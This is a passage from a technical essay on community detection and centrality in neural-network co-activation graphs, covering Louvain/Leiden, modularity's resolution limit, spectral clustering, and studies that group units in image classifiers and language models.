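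In *From Louvain to Leiden*, Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) ran the Louvain algorithm repeatedly on six large networks, starting each run from the previous result. Up to 16 per cent of the communities were disconnected. Up to 25 per cent were badly connected, meaning that running Louvain again inside the community could split it and raise the modularity. The repeated runs raised the overall modularity but made disconnected communities more common.

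The Leiden algorithm adds a refinement step before the collapse. Within each community, it starts again from single nodes and merges them only into subgroups that are well connected to the rest of that community. It then collapses each subgroup, rather than each whole community, into a single node. In the smaller graph, subgroups from the same community start out together but can later move to different communities.

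Leiden guarantees that every community is connected after each run. Repeated runs eventually reach a division in which moving any part of a community elsewhere would not improve the score. A single run is not enough for this. After the first run, Leiden had a higher share of badly connected communities than Louvain, and its share was lower only from the second run onwards.

This matters when a researcher assumes that the units in a community share a function. Traag and colleagues warn about this inference in biological and neurological networks. The two networks with the worst figures were sparse, with an average degree of about 6, compared with roughly 92 in Horta and colleagues' MobileNetV2 graph. Disconnected communities are probably rarer in such a dense graph, but Leiden was also faster in these tests, so there is little reason to risk them.

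### The Constant Potts Model

Louvain and Leiden are search procedures, and they can search for the highest value of other scores besides modularity. One of these is the Constant Potts Model, which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011) proposed in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*. In the form that the Leiden paper uses, the score to maximise is:

H = Σ_c [ e_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2 ]

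Here e_c is the number of edges inside community c, n_c is its number of nodes, and n_c(n_c − 1)/2 is its number of pairs of nodes. Each edge inside a community therefore adds 1 to the score, and each pair of nodes, linked or not, subtracts γ. The Constant Potts Model thus compares a community's density with a fixed threshold, γ, whereas modularity compares its number of internal edges with the number expected from its nodes' degrees.

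Keeping the two triangles apart scores 6 − 6γ, and merging them scores 7 − 15γ. Merging scores higher only if γ is below 1/9, the density of edges between the triangles. The density is 1/9 because one of the nine possible pairs has an edge. For any γ between 1/9 and 1, the model returns the two triangles.

In a correlation graph, total edge weight replaces the number of edges, so γ works as a threshold on the average weight. If γ is 0.2, the pairs of nodes in a good community have an average weight above 0.2, counting missing edges as zero. This makes γ easier to interpret than most community detection settings.

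Traag and colleagues also prove that deleting some whole communities from the graph leaves the division of the rest as the best one. Modularity lacks this property because its expected share depends on the total number of edges, so deleting one community can change the best division of the others.

The fixed threshold also has drawbacks. The model doesn't account for degree, so units that correlate with almost everything may form a dense group for that reason alone. A single threshold may also not work for the whole graph. Suppose one real community has a density of 0.3, while two others have a density of 0.9 each and 0.4 between them. Then γ must be below 0.3 to keep the first community whole, but above 0.4 to separate the other two.

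### Resolution parameters that run in opposite directions

Modularity can have a resolution parameter as well. The usual version multiplies the expected share by γ:

Q_γ = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − γ(dₛ/2L)² ]

Ordinary modularity has γ = 1. A higher γ increases the penalty on large communities, so the algorithm returns more and smaller ones, as it does in the Constant Potts Model. In Horta's usage, however, a higher resolution value gives fewer and larger communities.

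The second convention can be derived from random walks. In *Laplacian Dynamics and Multiscale Modular Structure in Networks*, Lambiotte, Delvenne and Barahona (2008) describe a walker who moves between nodes, choosing each edge with a probability proportional to its weight. Modularity is the probability that the walker is in the same community before and after one step, minus the probability that two independent walkers are in the same community. For the two triangles, these probabilities are 6/7 and 1/2, so modularity is again 0.357.

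The longer a walker continues, the larger a group must be for the walker to still be inside it. Walking time t can therefore serve as a resolution parameter, with higher values giving larger communities. In a simplified version that takes as little computation as ordinary modularity, t equals 1/γ.

| Parameter | A higher value gives | Value for ordinary modularity |
|---|---|---|
| γ in modularity | Smaller communities | 1 |
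| γ in the Constant Potts Model | Smaller communities | None |
| Walking time t | Larger communities | 1 |

Confusing the conventions can reverse a result. With the resolution set to 4 on the two triangles, the best division is one community containing all six nodes if the software treats the value as t, but a separate community for each node if it treats the value as γ in modularity. Researchers who report a resolution of 4 should also state which formula they used.

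### Spectral clustering and the normalised cut

Spectral clustering starts from a different question. The researcher decides on the number of groups, k, and asks how to divide the graph so that each group sends as small a share of its edge weight as possible to the others. The score is called the normalised cut, and low values are good. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, define it as:

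n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of its nodes' degrees. Each triangle in the example has one outgoing edge and a volume of 7, so the score is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.286. Dividing by the volume discourages cutting off a single weakly connected node, because that node's few edges would all be outgoing.

Finding the lowest normalised cut is also too slow on large graphs, so the algorithm solves an easier problem first. It gives each node a list of k numbers instead of a group label, and chooses them so that strongly connected nodes get similar numbers. These are the node's entries in the k eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. The normalised Laplacian is the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where A is the adjacency matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. The algorithm then treats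 each node's numbers as coordinates and uses k-means clustering to group nodes that lie close together.

For the two triangles with k = 2, the first eigenvector is the same for every node and so has no effect on the grouping. The second, scaled so that its largest entry is 1, is:

| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −1 | −1 |

The signs separate the triangles, and the two nodes that carry the joining edge lie nearest to the middle.

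Modularity is useful for comparing divisions with different numbers of communities, whereas the normalised cut doesn't allow a fair comparison because putting every node in one group gives a perfect score of zero. Filan and colleagues divided the weight graphs of their networks into 12 groups and report similar results with 4, 7 and 10 groups, but not with 2.

Filan and colleagues also found that some of their networks had a normalised cut of almost zero, apparently because a few small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest. The score was correct but gave little information about most of the network, so they retrained those networks until it was clearly above zero. A correlation graph could have the same problem if its cut-off leaves small fragments. The clustering was less stable on large image classifiers, and they raised the number of random starts for k-means from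 10 to 100.

### Communities too small for modularity

All these methods find the two triangles, but maximising modularity can give the wrong communities in a larger graph. One example is a ring of 30 groups of five nodes, with every pair inside a group linked and a single edge joining each group to the next. The obvious division has 30 communities, and Fortunato and Barthélemy calculate that its modularity is 0.876. Merging neighbouring groups in pairs raises the modularity to 0.888, so an algorithm that maximises modularity will not return the 30 communities.

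The reason lies in the expected share. Merging two communities raises Q whenever the number of edges between them is greater than:

d₁d₂ / 2L

Each group has a total degree of 22 and the ring has 330 edges, so the expected number of edges between two neighbouring groups is 22 × 22 / 660 = 0.73. The single edge between them exceeds this, so merging them raises modularity. With 20 groups in the ring, the expected number would be 1.1, and the groups would stay separate. Because of this resolution limit, whether modularity can detect a group depends on how large the rest of the graph is.

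Merging two communities can increase modularity when each has fewer than √(L/2) internal edges, where L is the number of edges in the graph, if they share only one edge and each has one edge to the rest of the graph. Horta and colleagues' MobileNetV2 graph has 184,144 edges, so the threshold is about 303. If all edges counted equally, two groups of 25 units could be fully linked inside, with 300 edges each, and merging them would still increase modularity. Communities with more outside connections can be merged at much larger sizes.

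It is harder to say whether this happens in a real co-activation graph. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, change the ring so that each group's outside connections keep the same total weight but are spread evenly over all the other groups. Merging groups then never increases modularity, however many groups there are. Dense correlation graphs may resemble this version more than the ring, in which case the resolution limit would affect them less.

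Raising γ can separate merged communities, and in the ring of 30 groups any value above 1.36 separates the neighbours. But Xiang and Hu (2011), in *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection*, show that large communities may break up before the small ones become visible. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, note that there is no principle for choosing γ in advance. They also doubt that any single global score can be used to find all the communities if their sizes vary widely.

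Choosing another score does not remove the choice of scale. According to *Estimating the resolution limit of the map equation in community detection* (2014), any global score for a simple division into groups must have either a resolution limit or a parameter that the researcher sets. The Constant Potts Model has such a parameter.

It helps to look at more than one scale. Louvain's first pass finds all 30 groups in the ring and its second merges them, so the intermediate divisions are worth keeping. Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend checking every community for smaller ones inside it. Researchers can also combine the divisions from several resolutions, as in the experiments on the language model Llama described in a later section.

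### Many divisions with nearly the same score

Even when the highest-scoring division is the right one, many other divisions may score almost as high. If a graph consists of k groups of similar size with few edges between them, merging two of the groups lowers modularity by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. Good and colleagues show that there are at least 2^(k − 1) ways to combine the groups, which is more than half a million for 20 groups. Dense graphs have many more combinations than sparse ones, so this problem may be worse in a correlation graph that avoids the resolution limit.

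High-scoring divisions of the same graph can disagree about its largest communities, which a researcher would be most likely to write about. Good and colleagues collected many such divisions of a bacterium's 482-node metabolic network and measured how much they differed. When they kept only the nine largest communities in each division and merged the rest, the average difference fell by just 0.05 per cent, so nearly all the disagreement concerned the large communities.

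A single run of Louvain or Leiden is weak evidence that two particular units belong together. It is better to run the algorithm many times and calculate the share of runs that put each pair of units in the same community. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021), a guide for research on brain networks, recommends recording these shares in a co-assignment matrix. Running community detection on this matrix gives a consensus division.

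If two units share a community in 98 runs out of 100, their grouping doesn't depend on the random order of the nodes. The grouping could still be wrong, because every run uses the same graph and the same score. For example, in the ring of 30 groups, every high-scoring run would merge some neighbouring groups.

### Communities in random graphs

Community detection algorithms also find communities in graphs that have none. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, consider a graph of 200 nodes in which each pair independently has a 2 per cent chance of being linked. A random division into seven equal groups would put about 8 edges inside each group. But so many divisions are possible that one typically has about 36 edges inside every group. Algorithms that maximise modularity search for that division, which has a modularity of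 about 0.5.

Fortunato and Barthélemy describe values above 0.3 or 0.4 as usually a clear sign of real communities. The random graph passes that test, and does so more easily than the two triangles. For S nodes with link probability p, Guimerà and colleagues estimate the modularity of a random graph as:

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/pS)^(2/3)

Since pS is roughly the average degree, the predicted modularity falls as the graph gets denser. For a random graph with as many nodes and edges as the MobileNetV2 graph, the formula gives about 0.08, though this extrapolates well beyond the sparse graphs used to check it. So a modularity of 0.3 would be quite notable in a dense graph but unremarkable in a sparse one.

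Modularity also tends to rise with the number of communities, and Good and colleagues advise against comparing detailed values across networks. A large neural network with a modularity of 0.6 isn't necessarily more modular than a small one with a modularity of 0.5. Each value needs its own comparison with randomised graphs of the same kind.

### Units that belong to several groups

Every method so far puts each unit in exactly one community. This is awkward for neural networks, because a unit that detects straps, for instance, might belong equally with the units for bags and the units for sandals.

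An example of such a unit is a node, C, shared by two triangles. Modularity is 0.111 whichever triangle C is grouped with. Louvain assigns C to one of them depending on the order of the nodes, and the result looks as definite as any other. Over many runs, C will be grouped with each triangle about half the time, so a co-assignment value near 0.5 can indicate a shared unit. It can also mean that the unit has no strong ties to either group.

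*A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (Pozo Montaño and Taboh, 2026) distinguishes two alternatives to such strict divisions. With overlapping communities, a node can be a full member of several groups. With fuzzy communities, it has a degree of membership in each, such as 0.5 and 0.5 for node C.

Clique percolation, an older method that allows communities to overlap, joins two triangles into a community only if they share an edge. The triangles in the example share only the corner C, so they remain separate communities and C belongs to both. In a dense correlation graph, though, chains of triangles that share edges would probably join almost all the units into one community, unless the researcher used larger fully linked groups instead of triangles.

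Strict divisions remain the most popular choice. Blondel and colleagues argue in their 2023 review that such divisions are easier to interpret than overlapping ones and have fewer parameters to estimate. These are reasonable reasons to use strict divisions for a first view of a network, but not evidence that its units really divide that way. Some researchers divide the units and the inputs jointly, an approach described in the next section.

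## What communities reveal about classes, topics and skills

A community-finding algorithm groups units, but its output doesn't show what the units in each group have in common. The easiest way to find out is to compare the groups with categories people already use. Horta and colleagues can do this because their graph includes the output units, each named for a class. Every community they report contains hidden units and at least two classes, so a reader can quickly judge whether the classes belong together.

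### Groups of image classes

The clothing communities from the first section pass this check fairly well. Only the bag is out of place, among the shoes. Horta and colleagues then raised the resolution parameter to get fewer, larger communities. Trousers and dresses joined the tops and coats, so one community held all the garments and the other held the shoes and the bag.

They repeated the analysis on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The network was MobileNetV2, which classified 94.43 per cent of the test pictures correctly. The table includes Horta's untrained copy of the network, mentioned in the first section.

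| Network | Resolution | Classes in each community | Modularity | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1.0 | deer, dog, horse / frog, bird, cat / airplane, ship, truck, automobile | 0.489 | 0.59 |
| Trained | 1.2 | all six animals / all four vehicles | 0.489 | 1 |
| Untrained | Not stated | airplane, cat, dog, ship / automobile, bird / deer, frog, horse, truck | 0.22 | −0.10 |

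The adjusted Rand index in the last column measures how well the groups match the division into animals and vehicles. It is based on the share of class pairs that both divisions keep together or both keep apart. After a correction for chance, identical divisions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

Horta and colleagues ran the Louvain algorithm ten times at the default resolution and got the same three communities each time. The communities therefore don't depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes. They might still depend on the network's random starting weights, since all ten runs used the same trained network.

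The split within the animals is harder to interpret. If both modularity values come from the ordinary formula, they are no reason to prefer three communities to two. The split also separates cats from dogs, the pair that CIFAR-10 classifiers typically confuse most. This fits poorly with the idea that a network makes most of its mistakes within communities, although this network may be unusual.

### How much chance could explain

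Four classes can be chosen from ten in 210 ways, so a random split into six and four would separate animals from vehicles once in 210 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the vehicle community. The merger of the two animal communities adds little evidence, because only three pairs of communities could have merged, and a random merger would join the animals one time in three.

The clothing result is less striking, because a random division into groups of the same sizes would put the three kinds of shoe together about once in 15 tries.

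These calculations assume that the reader chose the categories before seeing the groups. This matters for the network for handwritten digits, whose communities were 0, 2, 4 and 6; 5, 7, 8 and 9; and 1 and 3. Horta draws no conclusion from them because the meaning of digits is less clear, but a reader could notice that they separate odd from even numbers, with only the 8 out of place. Recognizing digits does not require learning this distinction. A random division into groups of these sizes would separate odd from even equally well about once in 13 tries, and a reader who also considered round digits, or digits with straight lines, would have more chances to find a pattern.

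### Similar pictures and confused classes

Even if chance didn't produce the groups, the network may have contributed little to them. Pictures of similar clothes have bright pixels in the same places, so clustering the average picture of each class might give much the same communities without a network. This seems less likely on CIFAR-10, because pixels alone might group airplanes, ships and birds together, since all three often appear against blue backgrounds.

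Comparing the trained MobileNetV2 with an untrained one shows that training connects the output units to their classes, but it can't separate what the network learned from what was already obvious in the pictures. Before training, the output unit labelled "cat" has random weights and is no more related to cats than any other output unit. The untrained communities could therefore match animals and vehicles only by luck, however similar the pictures were. To separate learning from picture similarity, a researcher would need to cluster the classes by their pixels, or by the average hidden activations they produce in an untrained network.

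The confusion matrix, another simple alternative, is a table that counts how often the network mistakes each class for each other class. It requires only the network's answers. The link between shared neighbours and confused classes, described in the first section, is good evidence that the graph reflects the network's behaviour. But the more closely the graph agrees with the confusion matrix, the less it adds to the matrix's description of the classes.

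The graph likely has one advantage over the confusion matrix, which contains almost no information about pairs of classes that the network seldom or never confuses. MobileNetV2 made about 557 mistakes on the 10,000 test pictures, spread over 45 pairs of classes. The correlations use every picture, including those the network classified correctly, so they can still show whether trucks are closer to frogs or to deer. However, correlations among the ten output units alone would have the same advantage, and Horta and colleagues do not report whether adding the hidden units changes the class groups.

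### From communities to a taxonomy

Ten classes are too few to test whether a graph captures a detailed hierarchy. In a later chapter of his thesis, Horta turns to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. He extracts a taxonomy, a tree that runs from general categories down to single classes, as follows:

1. Build the co-activation graph and keep the correlations above 0.3.
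2. Give every node an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that nodes in similar positions in the graph get similar lists. He tries two methods: Node2Vec, which learns the lists from random walks, and FastRP, which compresses the adjacency matrix.
3. Set the hidden units aside and keep only the embeddings of the classes.
4. Merge the two closest classes or clusters, and repeat until one cluster contains everything. The order of the merges gives a tree.
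5. Name the clusters after categories in WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Drop the clusters that get no name.

The fourth step is ordinary hierarchical clustering. Horta considered running a hierarchical community detection algorithm on the graph itself, but expected it to produce many clusters containing only hidden units, which would make the taxonomy harder to read.

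To choose the names, he scores how well each category fits each cluster:

F = 2 × (classes from the category in the cluster) / (classes in the cluster + classes in the category)

One CIFAR-10 community contains deer, dog and horse. The category "hoofed animal", which includes two of the ten classes, scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8 for this community. "Animal", which includes six, scores 2 × 3 / (3 + 6) = 0.67. "Hoofed animal" therefore fits better, even though it excludes dogs. An assignment algorithm then matches categories to communities so that no community gets two names.

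Horta checks the result in several ways. He correlates the similarity of two classes' embeddings with the number of times the network confuses them, and then with how close they are in WordNet. He also compares the links in the extracted taxonomy with those in WordNet, using an F-score on which 1 means a perfect match. The direct score counts only links to the category immediately above, such as German shepherd to shepherd dog. The transitive score also counts links to more distant categories, such as German shepherd to dog. These are the Node2Vec results:

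| Dataset and network | Correlation with mistakes | Correlation with WordNet | Direct score | Transitive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, untrained VGG-16 | – | – | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100, hierarchy-aware ResNet-18 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet, untrained VGG-16 | – | – | 0.22 | 0.03 |
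| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet, hierarchy-aware ResNet-152 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The untrained networks are more useful here than in the CIFAR-10 comparison, because they show how the procedure scores when the classes are attached to arbitrary units. A direct score of 0.50 is less impressive given that an untrained network gets 0.23. This baseline may be high because the naming step uses the true categories of the classes. The transitive scores are better evidence, since they rise from almost zero to around 0.4.

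The low correlations with mistakes on ImageNet may come from the size of the dataset. Its thousand classes form 499,500 pairs. If Horta used the standard validation set of 50,000 pictures, at least nine in ten pairs have no mistakes, and a rank correlation isn't very informative with so many ties.

The hierarchy-aware networks have extra branches that learn to predict broader categories during training. A good extraction method should find more of the hierarchy in a network that was taught it, and the scores for these networks are slightly higher. Horta's statistical tests find a significant difference in the transitive scores on both datasets. But the tests count different clustering settings on the same trained networks as separate observations, so they don't show that the difference would survive retraining. The scores in the table are also each network's best across the settings.

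A taxonomy with a decent overall score can still contain strange mistakes. In the taxonomy from the ImageNet version of VGG-16, the amphibian branch has seven wrong links, one of which places plants under amphibians. The same branch in the hierarchy-aware network's taxonomy has only one.

Horta cites earlier work that explored class hierarchies using only the confusion matrix, and argues that his method also captures the network's internal representations. He does not compare the scores of the two approaches, though this would be fairly easy because the clustering and naming steps could start from any measure of similarity between classes.

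The link between similar classes and mistakes also appears in text classifiers, and not only in convolutional networks. In *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models*, Weil, Horta and colleagues (2025) built co-activation graphs for two transformer text classifiers, a custom network and the pretrained language model BERT. They found clusters of related classes, and the models again made more mistakes between more similar classes. Both models still sort their inputs into a fixed list of classes, however, so their graphs have labelled output units.

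### Groups of neurons and topics in Qwen2.5

A language model that generates text has no output unit for "mathematics" or "translation", so researchers have to label the inputs instead. Three recent studies look for groups related to topics or skills, each with a different kind of measurement. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a co-activation method. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) uses pruning, which removes weights that a model can do without. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution.

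Yu and colleagues build a table with one row per neuron and one column per input text. Each cell holds the neuron's average absolute activation over the text's tokens. They rescale each row so that naturally active neurons don't dominate, then divide the rows and columns together into modules. Each module contains some neurons and the texts on which those neurons are most active. The table can also be treated as a graph with edges only between neurons and texts.

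The best division is the one that maximises:

score = ξ × B

B = K / (1/(n₁m₁) + 1/(n₂m₂) + … + 1/(nₖmₖ))

Here ξ is the average value of the cells inside the modules, K is the number of modules, and the first module has n₁ neurons and m₁ texts. B favours modules of similar size, whether or not the model has any. With four neurons and four texts, two modules of two neurons and two texts each give B = 2 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 4. A module with three neurons and three texts and another with one neuron and one text give B = 2 / (1/9 + 1) = 1.8. The uneven division would need an average activation more than twice as high to score higher.

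The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron to the module that gives the highest score, then does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until no neuron or text changes module. Like the strict divisions in the previous section, it puts every neuron in exactly one module.

Yu and colleagues applied the method to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They chose 1,200 texts from each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. Their algorithm scored higher than five other clustering methods, which is unsurprising because those methods were not designed to maximise that score.

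A better test is what they call informativeness. For each text, they average the activations in each module, which reduces the whole model to K numbers. A simple linear classifier then tries to predict the text's category from these numbers. On the 1,400 texts held back for testing, guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time. These are the results for the largest model with logistic regression as the classifier:

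| Number of modules | Accuracy with Yu and colleagues' modules | Accuracy with the best other clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

The modules carry information about the categories. The new method does better at every size, but beyond five modules its advantage over the best alternative is only 2 to 3 percentage points, so simpler clustering methods also recover most of the information.

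All five comparison methods cluster the same neurons by their activations, so the results don't show how well random groups of neurons, or a classifier without a language model, would do. Code, mathematics and translation requests use very different words, so a simple word count could probably separate many of the texts. If it did as well as the modules, the accuracy would reflect differences between the texts more than the organisation of the model.

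Yu and colleagues name the modules by giving another language model the texts that activate each one most strongly and asking what they have in common. In an example with five modules, the answers were instructions to adopt a persona or task, short direct queries, non-English content, creative writing, and algorithmic programming problems. Two of these describe the length and language of the text rather than a skill. The question also implies that the texts have something in common, so a language model would probably offer a description for randomly chosen texts too. Yu and colleagues conclude that all the modules correspond to interpretable functions, but testing this would require naming random groups of texts in the same way and checking whether people could tell those names from the modules' names.

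The modules become more specific as their number increases. A division into ten modules includes one for algorithmic programming, while a division into twenty includes separate ones for debugging code and for system programming. The animal communities split and merge in a similar way. But averaging over whole texts mostly shows which neurons are active in the same kinds of text, as in the earlier example of quotation marks and the word "said", so a neuron in the programming module may help to solve programming problems or may only respond to semicolons.

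### Human skill categories

Researchers have also looked beyond topics and asked whether a model is organised by mental skills such as memory, planning or social reasoning. Bhandari and colleagues say it is not and Han and colleagues say it is, but their methods differ so much that the two answers may not conflict.

Bhandari and colleagues studied three models: Llama, its chat version and Vicuna. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices, such as one of the matrices in a layer's attention mechanism. They first asked ChatGPT 3.5 which skills each question in 174 multiple-choice datasets requires, using at most 100 questions per dataset. Then they pruned the model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each module survived. The connection between a skill and a module is a sum over all the datasets:

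connection = Σ (questions that need the skill) × (importance of the module for the dataset)

A module's importance is the share of its weights that survive pruning, reduced if pruning changes the accuracy. In one graph, a heavy edge joins two skills that connect strongly to the same modules, and in the other, it joins two modules that connect strongly to the same skills. Bhandari and colleagues ran the Louvain algorithm on both graphs.

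The communities of skills did not match the categories of cognitive science, such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition, but the communities of modules had distinct mixtures of skills, with p-values below 0.05 for every model and level of pruning. Fine-tuning a community on datasets that matched its skills changed the weights more than fine-tuning the same number of random modules. It gave no clear advantage in accuracy, though, and fine-tuning all the modules worked best.

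The mismatch with human categories is weak evidence about the models, because the graph may mainly reflect the datasets. If planning and arithmetic are each needed for 80 questions in one dataset and 10 in another, the sum gives both skills the same connections to every module, whatever the model does internally. Skills that often appear in the same datasets will therefore be grouped together, and every later step depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's labels. The fine-tuning experiment is more informative because it tested whether the communities are useful, and there was little sign that they are.

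Han and colleagues work with single neurons and design their tasks to isolate one skill at a time. They use 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they calculate:

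score = (activation on the first problem − activation on the second) × gradient

The gradient is that of the model's preference between the two answers. A neuron that responds only to numbers or plus signs is about equally active on both problems, so the difference in its activation is close to zero. Taking the difference removes much of the effect of shared topic and vocabulary, which makes co-activation hard to interpret.

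Researchers took the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the strongest influence on each task and measured how much these sets overlapped, averaging over six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. When they clustered the tasks by overlap, the clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. A graph of these overlaps would have tasks as its nodes, so the clusters are groups of tasks rather than communities of neurons.

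If the overlap is the Jaccard similarity, as it is in the paper's diagram of the tasks, two tasks share about 23 per cent of their top neurons when they are in the same domain and about 6 per cent when they are in different domains. Two random sets of this size would share only 0.1 per cent. The domains are therefore distinct but overlapping, since even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce.

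Han and colleagues report that neuron overlap carries information about the domains beyond the similarity of the prompts, which suggests that the domains reflect more than similar wording. They also tested GPT-2, which performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that the full pattern appears only in models that can do the tasks, although GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than the other six models.

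The overlap may also come from similar answers. Most arithmetic and code tasks have numbers as answers, while many social tasks have words for emotions. A neuron that helps to choose between two numbers could matter for both addition and code without taking part in any reasoning that the two tasks share. The domain also includes closely related tasks, such as the same sums written in digits and in words, which raises the average overlap. Han and colleagues have causal evidence for the groups, because replacing the top neurons' activations lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in different domains. However, a neuron that helps to choose between numbers could contribute to that effect too.

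These results may also explain why Bhandari and colleagues found no match with human categories. Han and colleagues found that neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but that each domain mostly uses different neurons there. A method that treats an entire weight matrix as one node would combine the neurons of different domains. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so this is only one possible explanation.

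### What the graph adds to simpler data

Comparisons with methods that use no graph are rare in this literature, and one of the few that exist is unfavorable to the graph method. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) grouped 2,048 sparse autoencoder features from one layer of GPT-2 small. They built a small graph for each feature rather than a co-activation graph of the features. The nodes were the 30 tokens that appeared most often near the feature's strong activations, and an edge joined two tokens that appeared together at least three times.

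They measured how similar these graphs were and divided the features into ten clusters. For comparison, they clustered the features by their directions in activation space and by a token histogram, which counts the tokens near each feature's strong activations. They labelled each feature as symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed, based on the most common type among its top tokens. The purity of a clustering is the share of features whose label matches the most common label in their cluster.

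| Basis for clustering | Overall purity | Purity of alphabetic clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Directions in activation space | 0.754 | 0.000 |
| Token histogram | 0.854 | Not given here |

The histogram had an advantage, because the labels and the histogram both come from the tokens near each feature's strong activations. But the token graphs' score is unimpressive even without that comparison. When Fernandez-Boullon and his co-authors clustered the features by direction, the purity of the symbolic clusters was also 0.754, which suggests that "symbolic" was the most common label in every cluster. If so, about three quarters of all features are symbolic, and a single cluster containing every feature would also score 0.754. The token graphs improve on that by less than one percentage point.

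Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues say the graph complements the simpler methods because it found alphabetic clusters that the directions did not. This is reasonable, but the four labels depend only on the characters in a token, so they can't show whether the graph captures relationships between tokens, which is the main reason to build one.

Known categories are similarly limited in Horta and colleagues' work, where only ten of the 4,012 nodes in the MobileNetV2 graph have class names. A confusion matrix could perhaps group those ten equally well, but it contains nothing about the other 4,002. The graph mainly adds a proposed split of the hidden units between animals and vehicles, and the sensible grouping of the class names is only indirect evidence for that split.

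Horta and colleagues suggest testing the proposal by removing the central units of the shoe community, which should reduce accuracy on sandals more than on coats. They leave that experiment to future work.

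## Centrality and the units a task depends on

To remove the central units of the shoe community, a researcher first needs a rule for deciding which units are central. Network science has many such rules, called centrality measures, which score each node by its position in the graph. A high score is supposed to mark an important node.

### Four scores on a five-unit graph

In an invented graph of five hidden units, edge A-B has weight 0.9, B-C has weight 0.3, and C-D and C-E each have weight 0.4. A and B form one community, and C, D and E form the other.

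| Unit | Degree | Share of total degree | PageRank | Betweenness | Participation coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.201 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.300 | 0.268 | 3 | 0.38 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.275 | 0.291 | 5 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0 | 0 |

Degree is again the sum of a unit's edge weights, so a high value can come from many edges or from a few very strong ones.

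PageRank, which Google's founders developed for ranking web pages, also takes account of the neighbours' scores. Horta and colleagues calculate it with this formula:

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ PR(j)/D(j)

N is the number of units, Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j, D(j) is j's degree, and the sum runs over i's neighbours. The score is the share of time that a random walker spends on the unit in the long run. At each step, the walker follows an edge with probability d, choosing heavier edges more often, and otherwise jumps to a random unit. The usual value of d, called the damping factor, is 0.85, which gives the scores in the table. For unit C, the formula works out as:

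PR(C) = 0.15/5 + 0.85 × (0.3 × 0.268/1.2 + 0.120 + 0.120) = 0.291

B has the highest degree, but C has the highest PageRank because D and E are connected only to C and pass their whole scores to it.

Betweenness counts the shortest paths between other units that run through a given unit. B lies on the paths from A to the three units on the other side, so it scores 3. Horta compares nodes with high betweenness to bridges that keep groups connected. The comparison makes sense when something travels along the edges, as rumours do in a social network, but nothing travels along a correlation. The researcher has also compared A with D directly and found the correlation too weak to keep, so the path between them means little. At most, high betweenness shows that a unit resembles two groups that don't resemble each other.

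The participation coefficient measures how evenly a unit's edges are spread over the communities:

P(i) = 1 − Σₛ (Dₛ(i)/D(i))²

Dₛ(i) is the total weight of the edges from unit i to community s. B has three quarters of its edge weight inside its own community and a quarter outside, so its score is 1 − 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.375. A unit with a score of 0 might be a specialist that correlates only with other shoe units, while a unit with a high score has edges throughout the network. The score depends on the division into communities, so an unstable division makes the score unstable.

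### Removing the most and least central units

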